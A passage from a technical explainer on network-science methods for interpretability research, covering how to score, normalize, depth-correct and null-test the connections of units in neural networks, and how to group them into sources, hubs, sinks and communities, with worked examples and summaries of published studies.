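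Averages also reward units for being active often. Ameisen and colleagues define an expected residual attribution for the edge from feature i to feature j:

V_ij × E[a_i 1(a_j > 0)]

V_ij is again the virtual weight, a_i is the activation of i, E is the average over text, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when j is active and 0 when it isn't. This is similar to averaging the edges of many attribution graphs, except that it leaves out influence through attention. If one feature is active on 10% of tokens and another on 1%, the first can have ten times the out-strength, even if both have the same weights and are equally strong when active. The researcher may want to measure this, but it is a different property from having many connections. Averaging only over the tokens on which i is active would remove most of this effect.

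### Normalizing

Normalizing puts edges on a common scale. Cosine similarity does this by dividing out the lengths of the vectors. Another method divides each edge by the sum of the edges into the same unit, so each edge becomes a share of that unit's total input. In the six-unit example, this second method lowers the edge a→c from 0.9 to 0.9/1.7 = 0.53 and raises b→d from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7 = 0.86.

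After this step, every unit that has inputs has an in-strength of exactly 1, so in-strength can no longer distinguish between units. Out-strength is now the sum of a unit's shares of other units' inputs, which is 1.48 for b and 1.47 for c. Dividing by the total of the outgoing edges instead makes all out-strengths equal.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. A unit that adds a vector of a given length therefore changes the stream proportionally much less in a late layer than in an early one, and its raw output weights don't reflect this difference.

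### Influence over all paths

So far the scores have counted only direct edges, but b also affects e and f through c and d. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so b→c→f has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Matrix multiplication adds up such products. The entry of A² for a pair of units is the total strength of all two-step paths between them, A³ covers three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

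B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a layered network the sum always ends, because no path can have more steps than there are layers to cross.

In the example, b and c tie on direct out-strength, with 1.6 each. The two-step paths from b add 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 through c and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through d, which raises b's score to 3.06. Unit c has no two-step paths, so its score stays at 1.6.

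| Unit | In-strength, direct | In-strength, all paths | Out-strength, direct | Out-strength, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.57 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.06 |
| c | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| d | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| e | 0.9 | 2.16 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 1.3 | 2.97 | 0 | 0 |

When the scores include all paths, c drops from first place (tied with b on out-strength) to third on both scores, behind units at the ends of the network. It is still the only unit with a substantial score in both directions.

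The formula suits only edges that measure direct influence. Ablation edges already include indirect effects, so summing over paths would count them twice. With signed edges, paths can also cancel. If b→c is −0.8, the paths from b to f add up to 0.2 − 0.72 + 0.12 = −0.4, while the same sum with absolute values is 1.04.

### How circuit tracing prunes its graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use this sum to decide which parts of an attribution graph to keep. They take the absolute values of the edges, normalize those into each node to sum to 1, and compute B. A node's score is its total influence on the output nodes, with each output node weighted by the probability the model assigns to the corresponding token.

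In the six-unit network, for example, 9/13 of f's input after normalization comes from c and 2/13 each from b and d. If f is the only output, the scores are 0.69 for c, 0.61 for b, 0.39 for a, 0.15 for d and 0 for e. The scores of a and b add to 1 because all of f's input originates from one or the other.

The algorithm then ranks the nodes by score and keeps the highest ones while their running total stays within 80% of the sum of all scores. Here c and b together account for 71%, and adding unit a would bring the total to 92%, so the algorithm keeps only c and b besides the output. Unit c now has one incoming edge instead of two, even though unit a supplies more than half of c's input.

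A similar step prunes the remaining edges. It multiplies each normalized edge by the score of the node it enters, then keeps the strongest edges up to 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues describe both thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. Pruning with these thresholds typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, so degrees counted on a pruned graph depend heavily on the thresholds used.

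There is good evidence that summing over paths is worthwhile. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence over all paths predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then by how active it was.

### Katz centrality, PageRank and CheiRank

Leo Katz introduced a similar sum in 1953 to measure status in social networks. Katz centrality multiplies the strength of a path by a factor α for each step, so long paths count less:

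αA + α²A² + α³A³ + … = (I − αA)⁻¹ − I

With α = 0.5, b's outgoing score in the example is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.46 = 1.165 and c's is 0.8, so b is 46% ahead, compared with 91% when α is 1. A very small α restores the ranking by direct strength. Networks with loops need an α small enough to keep the sum finite, but layered networks have no such limit. Errors in the edges multiply along a path, making estimates for long paths less reliable, which is a reason to choose an α below 1.

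PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, follows an imaginary walker through the network. At each step the walker follows one of the current unit's outgoing edges with probability α, choosing strong edges more often, and otherwise jumps to a random unit. A unit's score is the share of time that the walker spends there:

P_j = α Σ_i P_i A_ij / s_i + (1 − α)/n

where s_i is the out-strength of i and n is the number of units. From a unit without outgoing edges, the walker always jumps at random. PageRank measures incoming influence, and an edge from an important unit counts for more. CheiRank is the same calculation with every arrow reversed, so it measures outgoing influence.

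With the usual α of 0.85, the six-unit network has PageRanks of 0.27 for f, 0.21 for e, 0.20 for c, 0.13 for d and 0.09 for a and b. The CheiRanks are 0.27 for b, 0.21 for a and c, 0.12 for d and 0.09 for e and f. Again c is the only unit that scores well on both. Because of the division by s_i, PageRank reflects how a unit's outgoing influence is split among its targets but not how much there is in total. Unit d's two outgoing edges are only 0.1 and 0.2, yet a walker at d is as likely to follow one of them as a walker at c is to follow one of c's much stronger edges.

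*Google matrix analysis of C.elegans neural network* (Kandiah and Shepelyansky, 2013) applied both measures to a network of 279 neurons and 2,990 connections from the nervous system of a small worm. The two scores were nearly unrelated, with a correlation measure of 0.125, compared with about 4 for Wikipedia, where pages with many incoming links also tend to have many outgoing ones. The five neurons that ranked highest on both scores together were all interneurons, which fits the idea of a hub because interneurons pass signals between other neurons.

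Less intuitively, sensory neurons ranked high on PageRank and motor neurons high on CheiRank. Sensory neurons bring signals into the network and motor neurons pass them on to muscles, so we would expect the opposite. A reversal like this is a good reason to check the direction of the edges, because reading a matrix the wrong way swaps sources and sinks. Kandiah and Shepelyansky write the connection from j to i as S_ij, and Ameisen and colleagues also put the target before the source, but A_ij here runs from i to j.

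Normalization also changed the ranking. When Kandiah and Shepelyansky divided the PageRank scores by a measure of each neuron's incoming connections, important sensory neurons replaced the interneurons at the top.

### Depth

An early unit has more later units to influence, and a late unit has more earlier units that can influence it. This is enough to create sources and sinks even if the network has no interesting structure.

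Suppose 1,000 units stand in a fixed order and each connects to each later unit with a probability of 2%. The 100th unit has 900 possible targets and 99 possible inputs, so on average it has 18 outgoing edges and about 2 incoming ones. The 900th has about 2 outgoing and 18 incoming, and the 500th has about 10 of each. Labeling units by raw degree would therefore make early units sources, late units sinks and middle units hubs, even though the graph is random. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random acyclic networks*, derive that average in-degree and out-degree change linearly with position when every pair is equally likely to be connected.

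Counting indirect influence makes the problem worse. Karrer and Newman calculate that the number of units a given unit can reach changes exponentially with its position, as long as the network is large and its paths seldom meet. With an average of two edges per unit, the first unit has about twice as many direct targets as a unit in the middle, but it can reach about 55 units, counting itself, while the middle unit can reach about 7.

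One correction is to divide each unit's score by its number of possible partners. In the six-unit example, b and c tie with a direct out-strength of 1.6, but b could influence four later units and c only two, so the corrected scores are 0.4 for b and 0.8 for c.

A more general correction compares each unit with others in the same layer:

z = (x − μ)/σ

where x is the unit's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its layer. A z of 3 means that the unit is three standard deviations above its layer's average.

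Citation researchers have tested this approach, since older papers have had more time to collect citations, just as early units have more possible targets. In *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016) divided 449,935 physics papers into 40 age groups and checked how evenly the top 1% of papers were spread across the groups. The unevenness was about 55 times the variation expected by chance for citation counts and 117 times for PageRank. When they compared each paper only with about 1,000 others of similar age, these figures fell to 0.9 and 1.5. Dividing each score by the average for papers of similar age didn't remove the bias, because the spread of the scores relative to their average also depended on age.

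Mariani and colleagues also tested five measures on 87 papers that journal editors had selected as milestones. The corrected PageRank was the best overall at identifying them. Ordinary PageRank did about as well on old papers but missed recent ones.

If the comparison group covers too wide a range, the bias returns, and if it is too small, the scores become erratic. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) reports that there is no principled rule for deciding which papers count as similar in age. In a neural network, the layer is an obvious choice and works well when it has thousands of neurons. But a layer may have only a few dozen attention heads, so a researcher might need to combine neighboring layers.

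Comparing units within a layer also assumes that every layer has the same share of high-scoring units. If a model's middle layers contain more hubs, this correction will hide the difference, because it only shows whether a unit is unusual for its layer.

### The noise floor

Because superposition makes features' directions overlap, nearly every pair of units has some connection, whether or not the model uses it.

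The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. If a unit with no real connections is compared with 100,000 others, about 100 of the cosines will still be above 0.051 or below −0.051. The squares of all the cosines will add up to about 100,000/4,096, or 24. Twenty real connections with a cosine of 0.3 each would add only 1.8 to that sum, so the score would be almost entirely noise.

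To reduce the noise, a researcher can repeat the calculation with random directions, set the threshold at a high percentile of the results, and compare each unit's score with that of a typical random direction. This works if the unwanted connections behave like random ones and the real connections are larger, but in trained networks the real connections often aren't larger.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then reproduce them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so every other connection is interference. They then trained a more realistic network to compute combinations of 128 features within 16 dimensions. In that network, some interference weights were as large as real ones, so no size threshold could separate the two. Olah and colleagues call these results very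 preliminary, but later research found the same overlap in a language model.

That research is the study by Turner and colleagues. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They measured each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when the weight is removed. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

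effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. A large contribution to a token with a probability near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the variance.

They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. For example, the largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight could only make predictions worse, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. A degree count based on size would include it and might leave out smaller weights that the model relies on.

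Effectiveness is a better basis for a threshold. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But effectiveness varies continuously over about ten orders of magnitude, so the researcher still has to choose where to cut. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Raising the target from 90% to 99% would therefore multiply the average degree by more than five.

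Scoring weights one at a time also misses how they act together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a toy network like the one in Olah and colleagues' study, with a 128 × 128 matrix of virtual weights. It tested a learned ranking of the weights by keeping only the top ones and setting the rest to zero. With the right number of weights kept, the pruned network had a lower loss than the original, which shows that some of the discarded weights had been raising the loss. The other methods it tried had trouble with the interference weights.

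These measurements take a lot of compute, and Turner and colleagues say that they don't scale well to the largest models. Ameisen and colleagues ran a simpler check on their 18-layer model by looking for pairs of features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights (those beyond the 99.9999th percentile) connected such pairs, though some of these connections may matter on rarer text.

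### Null models

Researchers test whether a pattern is more than chance by comparing the real graph with many randomized versions of it. A null model specifies which properties the randomization preserves, and those properties can't explain a difference between the real graph and the random ones.

The most common null model keeps every unit's in-degree and out-degree and shuffles which units are connected. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) gives a simple algorithm for networks whose units have an order. The algorithm cuts every edge in half, so that each unit has as many loose incoming and outgoing ends as it had edges. It then goes through the units in order and joins each incoming end to a free outgoing end chosen at random from earlier units. The paper's edges point backward, like citations, so this description reverses their direction. The paper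 also gives a looser version that fixes only the expected number of edges.

This kind of null model suits claims about how edges are arranged. One is that a network has an unusual number of some motif, a small pattern such as two units that both influence a third. Another is that hubs connect mainly to one another, which network scientists call a rich club. *A Path Already Walked* gives the usual measure:

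Φ_norm(k) = Φ(k)/Φ_rand(k)

Φ(k) is the density of edges among units with a degree above k, and Φ_rand(k) is its average in the randomized graphs. Units with many edges are likely to be connected to one another even by chance, so only a ratio Φ(k)/Φ_rand(k) above 1 is evidence of a rich club.

The shuffling must also preserve the order of the layers. Karrer and Newman tested their model on 27,221 physics papers and found that it predicted the connections between papers of different ages well. A shuffle that ignored publication dates would have been wrong, and might have led a researcher to mistake the effect of time for a discovery. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2010) compared four ways of randomizing directed acyclic graphs. Whether the degrees of connected nodes seemed unusually related depended on which properties the randomization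 kept.

None of these null models can show that a unit's degree is unusually high, because the unit has the same degree in every randomized graph. In the six-unit example with a threshold of 0.5, the original graph is the only one without double edges that has the same degrees and layers, so unit c is a hub in every shuffle, however important it is.

A claim about degree needs a null model that lets degree vary but holds more ordinary explanations fixed. The null model has to keep the order of the layers and the density of edges between each pair of layers, because otherwise the test may only detect depth. It also has to keep the length of each unit's vectors, at least if the edges are raw products of weights, because doubling a unit's output vector doubles all its outgoing edges. If the edges are averages over text, it should also keep each unit's activation frequency. In a weight graph,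 a researcher can replace each unit's vectors with random ones of the same length and recalculate the edges. In a graph of measured effects, the researcher can shuffle edges between the same two layers among units that are active about equally often.

Among the 1,000 units with random connections, a late unit can be slightly more unusual by such a test than an early unit with four times as many edges. The 100th unit has 18 outgoing edges on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so 40 edges would be 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. The 900th unit has 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so 10 edges would be 5.7 standard deviations above the mean.

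A null model that fixes too few properties of the graph is easy to reject. In the single-cell model, features had an average of 343 edges and a median of 284, and the largest had 2,138. If the edges were placed at random, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 19 (the square root of 343), so even the median feature is about three standard deviations below the average. This shows that the edges aren't spread evenly, but not whether the features with the most edges are special or just more active than the rest.

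The threshold for a high score should also depend on the number of units tested. If a researcher tests 10,000 units and calls a score high when it exceeds 99.9% of the scores in the randomized graphs, about 10 units will pass by chance. A stricter test records the highest score in each randomized graph and accepts only units whose scores exceed nearly all of these maximums.

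## Splitting units into groups by their scores

A researcher can plot each unit as a point, with its incoming influence score on one axis and its outgoing influence score on the other, then group the units by drawing boundaries in the plot. Different rules for drawing the boundaries can put the same unit in different groups.

### Cut-offs, rankings, strata and clusters

The simplest rule sets a cut-off on each score. This gives four groups: sources, hubs, sinks and peripheral units, which score low in both directions. In the six-unit network, the average in-strength and average out-strength are both 0.77. With this average as the cut-off, a and b are sources, c is a hub, e and f are sinks, and d is peripheral. Raising both cut-offs to 1 makes e peripheral too, because its in-strength is only 0.9.

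Another rule ranks units by their outgoing score minus their incoming score. This difference is the weighted form of causal flow.

| Unit | In-strength | Out-strength | Group, cut-off 0.77 | Group, cut-off 1 | Outgoing minus incoming | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.1 | source | source | +1.1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1.6 | source | source | +1.6 | 1 |
| c | 1.7 | 1.6 | hub | hub | −0.1 | 3 |
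| d | 0.7 | 0.3 | peripheral | peripheral | −0.4 | 4 |
| e | 0.9 | 0 | sink | peripheral | −0.9 | 5 |
| f | 1.3 | 0 | sink | sink | −1.3 | 6 |

Ranking units by causal flow needs no cut-off, but it can't identify hubs. Here it places c next to the peripheral unit d. The ranking also follows the order of the layers exactly, so in a larger network the scores need to be corrected for depth before the subtraction.

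Cut-offs are often percentiles, such as the top 10% on each score. Among 10,000 units, 1,000 would be high on incoming influence and 1,000 on outgoing influence. If the two scores were unrelated, about 100 units would be high on both by chance, so finding 100 of these hubs wouldn't need any explanation. If both scores rise with how often a unit is active, that alone will produce more than 100 hubs.

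Dividing units into equal-sized groups avoids having to choose a cut-off. The researcher sorts the units by one score and divides the list into, for example, ten groups. Equal group sizes suit ablation experiments, because removing 500 units usually does more damage than removing 50, whatever their scores. Sorting and dividing the units within each layer also gives every group the same mix of layers. However, a group can contain units with very different scores. In the single-cell model, for example, splitting the features into two halves would put a feature with 300 edges in the same group as one with more than 2,000.

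The last rule uses a clustering algorithm to set the boundaries. The best-known one, k-means, starts with k points as provisional centers and assigns each unit to the nearest. It then moves each center to the average position of its units and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. With k = 3, the best grouping of the six units is {a, b}, {c} and {d, e, f}. With k = 4, it is {a, b}, {c}, {d, e} and {f}, the same as with cut-offs of 1. Because k-means uses distances, the two scores need a common scale, and a few units with enormous scores can each end up alone in a cluster. Taking logarithms of the scores first makes such single-unit clusters less likely.

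### When the scores have no gap

These rules always produce groups, even when the scores form no clusters. For example, k-means with k = 4 will divide a featureless cloud of points into four parts, and a researcher can easily name each one.

Before treating the groups as real kinds of unit, a researcher can measure the scores again on different prompts and count how many units change groups. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, about three in ten of the units in the top 10% the first time will fall outside it the second time, because many units lie close to the boundary.

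If there is no gap in the scores, they contain more information than the groups do. The researcher can plot an outcome, such as the damage from ablation, against the whole range of scores. A steady rise is better evidence than a difference between two groups, because it doesn't depend on where the boundary is. If an experiment needs groups, the researcher can compare the top and bottom tenths, or repeat the analysis with several cut-offs.

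### Two identical circuits

All these rules produce role groups, whose members have similar scores. Role groups differ from communities, whose members have many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network.

Grouping by degree and grouping by community can give very different results. For example, a network might contain the six-unit circuit twice, as units a to f and a′ to f′, with no edges between the copies. One copy might process French and the other computer code. With the threshold at 0.5, c and c′ each have two incoming and two outgoing edges, so any rule based on degree groups them as hubs. It also groups a and b with a′ and b′ as sources. A community method instead separates the two copies and groups c with its own sources and sinks.

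The degrees identify the hubs, which the communities don't, but they don't show which units work on French. Ablating the hubs c and c′ would damage the model's handling of both French and code, while ablating the community a to f would leave its handling of code intact.

### Modularity

Most community methods need a measure of how good a division is. The standard one is modularity, the share of edges that fall within communities minus the share that would do so by chance. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, give the usual formula for a graph without directions:

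Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

Here m is the number of edges, k_i is the degree of unit i, c_i is its community, and δ is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the expected number of edges between i and j in a random graph where every unit keeps its degree.

In a directed graph, chance also depends on direction. An edge is more likely to run from a unit with many outgoing edges to one with many incoming edges than the other way around. Leicht and Newman therefore let unexpected edges count for more:

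Q = (1/m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i^out k_j^in / m] δ(c_i, c_j)

Their paper numbers the edges in the opposite direction. The edges above run from i to j, as in *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026).

The doubled circuit has ten edges. If each copy is a community, all ten fall within communities. Each copy has five outgoing and five incoming edge ends, so the share of edges expected within it by chance is 5 × 5/100 = 0.25, and Q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Grouping the units into sources, hubs and sinks instead leaves no edge within a group, and Q is −0.16. The role groups therefore score worse than a random division on this measure, even though they are a good way to group the units.

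Maximizing modularity would divide the two copies further, because splitting b and d off from the rest of their circuit, and making the same split in the other copy, raises Q to 0.52. To control the size of communities, *A Path Already Walked* includes a resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the expected number of edges. With γ = 0.8, the division into two whole circuits scores higher than the finer one, 0.60 to 0.58. The number of communities found in a network therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

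The chance term can also be wrong for a neural network. The −0.16 for the role groups comes entirely from the expected number of edges among the hubs, but c and c′ are in the same layer and can't influence each other. With a null model that only allows edges from earlier layers to later ones, that expected number would be 0, and so would the score.

Leicht and Newman tested the directed formula on an artificial network of 32 nodes. They placed the edges at random, divided the nodes into two equal groups, and made edges between the groups point more often from the first to the second. The undirected method did not detect the groups, while the directed one misplaced one node. On 1,225 political blogs, where conservative and liberal sites mostly linked to their own side, the two methods gave very similar results.

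*Community detection for directed networks revisited using bimodularity* (2025) argues that even the directed formula largely ignores direction. If i and j are in the same community, the edge i→j contributes as much as j→i would if all the degrees stayed the same. The paper instead looks for pairs of communities, one that sends edges and one that receives them. This is closer to using separate incoming and outgoing scores, since a unit can belong to one group as a sender and another as a receiver.

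### Hubs inside communities and hubs between them

Once a network has communities, two hubs with the same degree can have quite different positions. One may have all its edges inside its own community, while the other connects several. Network scientists call the first a provincial hub and the second a connector hub, and use the participation coefficient to tell them apart:

P_i = 1 − Σ_s (k_is / k_i)²

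Here k_i is the number of edges of unit i, and k_is is the number of those edges that go to or come from units in community s. A hub with 12 edges, all within one community, has a P of 0. If its edges are split equally among three communities, P is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. The maximum is 1 − 1/n for n communities.

The formula ignores direction, but a researcher can apply it to incoming and outgoing edges separately. For example, a unit might have six incoming edges, all from its own community, and six outgoing edges, two to each of three communities, including its own. Its incoming P is 0 and its outgoing P is 0.67, which suggests that it passes the result of one specialized computation to several communities. Calculating P from all twelve edges together gives 0.5, which doesn't show the difference between the unit's inputs and outputs.

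A high P doesn't necessarily mean that a unit plays a special connecting role. In a network with five communities of equal size and edges placed at random, a typical unit with many edges would have a P of nearly 0.8. *A Path Already Walked* also requires a stable division into communities before anyone calculates P, since moving one boundary can turn a provincial hub into a connector.

### Early work on communities in neural networks

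Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, worked with small networks and grouped the units of each layer separately. Their algorithm puts two units in the same community if they have similar positive and negative connections to the same units in the neighboring layers. As in role groups, the members of a community don't need to be connected to one another. But the algorithm compares which neighbors units have, not just how many, so it would separate c from c′.

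One of their experiments closely resembles the case of the two identical circuits. They generated data from three independent networks with the same architecture, side by side, and trained a single network on the data. In each layer, the algorithm found three communities that degree scores could not have separated, and each community matched one of the original networks.

To find out what a community does, Watanabe and colleagues measured its effects in both directions. For the incoming effect of input i on community c, they replaced the input with its average over the training data and measured how much the units' activations changed:

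v_ic^in = √[(1/n) Σ_k Σ_t (o_kt − z_kt)²]

The sums run over the units k in the community and the n training examples t, o is a unit's normal activation, and z is its activation after the replacement. For the outgoing effect, they replaced the activations of the whole community with their averages and measured the change in each output j:

v_cj^out = √[(1/n) Σ_t (y_jt − z_jt)²]

Here y is the normal output and z is the changed output. Each community gets a list of incoming effects, one per input, and a list of outgoing effects, one per output. Summing each list would give two scores similar to in-strength and out-strength, but the lists also show which inputs affect the community and which outputs it affects. In a network that predicted the prices of three vegetables from the previous 36 months, one community in the second hidden layer mainly affected the prediction for taro, and another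 affected the predictions for the other two vegetables.

In a network that classified simple drawings, several communities in the same layer had similar effects, so it was hard to give each one a distinct role. Watanabe and colleagues suggested treating every unit as its own community, calculating its two lists, and clustering units with similar lists. This would group units by role using much more information than two totals.

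A method that finds communities in a trained network may be finding them in any network. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested this by shuffling the weights within each layer. They studied image classifiers and used the size of each weight as an undirected edge. A spectral algorithm placed strongly connected neurons near one another in an abstract space and applied k-means to the result. They judged the clusters X_1 to X_k by the normalized cut:

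n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W is the total weight of the edges that leave a cluster, and vol is the sum of its neurons' strengths. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary.

The trained networks often had better clusters than their shuffled versions, but the difference was modest. Filan and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using dropout, which randomly silences neurons, and removed 90% of the weights. With ten clusters, the n-cut averaged 6.69, compared with 7.42 after shuffling. This means that 67% of the edge weight at an average cluster crossed its boundary, compared with 74% in the shuffled networks. All ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the shuffling also changed each neuron's degree, so uneven degrees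 may account for part of the gap.

Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits side by side and found that clustering depended on the task. Relative to their shuffled versions, the trained networks were more clustered when the two digits were independent and had to be added than when both digits were always the same. This makes sense because the addition task lets a network process each digit separately before combining them.

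Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, then used ablation to test whether such clusters matter. They removed the part of a cluster in one layer, measured the drop in accuracy, and compared it with the drops from removing 19 random groups of the same size in that layer. The Fisher statistic combines the clusters' percentiles p among the random groups:

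F = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i

A low percentile means a cluster was unusually important. Chance alone would give an F of about 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the drop for a cluster and μ is the average drop for its random groups. It is 1 if a typical cluster matters as much as a random group. The table gives results for clusters based on weights across the whole network.

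| Network and task | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small plain network, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 |

In all four networks, more clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but in two of them, the typical cluster mattered less than a random group. A cluster would get an effect measure of 0.68 if removing it did only about half as much damage as removing random neurons. Community detection can therefore help researchers find some important groups, but not every group it finds is important. Removing a cluster also tended not to hurt performance on particular image classes more than removing random neurons did, so the clusters didn't specialize in classes such as cats or trucks.

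### Communities in language models

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They ran prompts such as a request for the capital of China and kept the five most active features at each token. They added an edge between two features in neighboring layers if the features had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed every feature active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text and treated each remaining connected piece of the graph as a component.

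Removing the common features makes the components easier to interpret, because a feature that is active in many contexts can join unrelated pieces into one. It also discards likely hubs before the method forms the groups. The edges are only correlations, and any two features that are active only on the word "China" in the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1.

The interventions are stronger evidence. For most prompts, only two or three components had much effect on the output when Deng and colleagues ablated them. They then used differently worded prompts and tried to change the model's answers by ablating the component for one concept and amplifying the component for another. When they asked about China's language with the China component ablated and the Nigeria component amplified, the model answered "English". They also changed the relation, for example from a country's language to its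 capital, and changed both at once. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

| Task | Changed concept | Changed relation | Changed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the components clearly control the answer. The results for verbs are much weaker, and changing the relation to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues also didn't select the components automatically. They used ablation effects to choose the components for countries, and combined several components for the other two tasks. The experiments therefore show that some of the components are useful groups, but not that all of them are.

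In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used much larger units: the weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers of three language models with about 7 billion parameters. They call these matrices modules. Their edges don't measure influence at all. They first had ChatGPT label which of 53 skills, such as planning or reading, the questions in 174 test datasets required. For each dataset, they pruned the model and recorded what share of each module's weights survived, adjusted for the change in accuracy. Combining the two gave every module a skill profile, and the edge between two modules is the sum over skills of the products of their profiles:

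P_kl = Σ_i B_ik B_il

Here B_ik is the strength of the link between skill i and module k. The edge is the same in both directions, so the graph can have hubs but no sources or sinks.

Bhandari and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm to find communities. It moves units between groups as long as modularity rises, then merges each group into a single node and repeats. The result depends partly on chance, so they ran it 100 times and grouped modules that often ended up together. Most modules had participation coefficients between 0.6 and 1, which Bhandari and colleagues interpret as a sign of strong integration across communities. But in a dense graph, most units would have high values even if the edges were random.

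The communities had significantly different mixes of skills, which is not very surprising because the graph was built from skill profiles. A better test was to fine-tune (train further) only the modules in one community, on datasets that matched its skills. The control was to fine-tune the same number of modules of the same types from nearby layers. Accuracy was about the same, and fine-tuning all the modules worked best. The community's weights changed more during training than the control modules' weights, but this brought no clear benefit. The communities may still describe something about the models, but they didn't identify the best modules to train for a skill.

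A more selective kind of edge might give better communities. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* connects two SAE features only if they remain related after accounting for other features, and uses resampling to estimate what chance would produce. Its graphs are sparse, modular and stable when the data change. This method can remove an edge between two features that merely share an input, as b and c did in the four-unit network, if that input is also one of the features. It can also introduce a false edge, because two independent causes of the same feature become related once that feature's value is known.

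### Input features and output features

The closest practical use of a two-score split is in research on steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its text toward a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each SAE feature on how well it reflects the input and how strongly it changes the output.

Both scores start from the same list of 20 tokens, ℓ, which a method called the logit lens provides. It multiplies the feature's direction by the model's last matrix to find the tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, T, that are also in this list:

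S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then look at the highest-ranked token from the list, ℓ*, and combine its rank r with its probability p:

P = (1 − r(ℓ*)/|V|) × p(ℓ*)

S_out = P with the feature amplified − P in the normal run

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose amplifying a feature raises one of its tokens from a low probability to 0.8, with a rank near the top. The output score is then close to 0.8.

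Among 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of two versions of Gemma 2, only a few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

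The few features with high input and output scores behaved more like the first example. One in layer 18 had "contact" as its top token, but amplifying it mostly produced "lenses". Arad and colleagues conclude that these hybrid features may be less suitable for steering, despite their high output scores.

To test whether the output score is useful, they removed features scoring below various cut-offs and counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 tokens per text without a cut-off to between 1.1 and 1.4 with a cut-off of 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The average also rose among late layers alone, from about 0.8 to the same range, so the gain is not fully explained by high output scores being found mostly in late layers.

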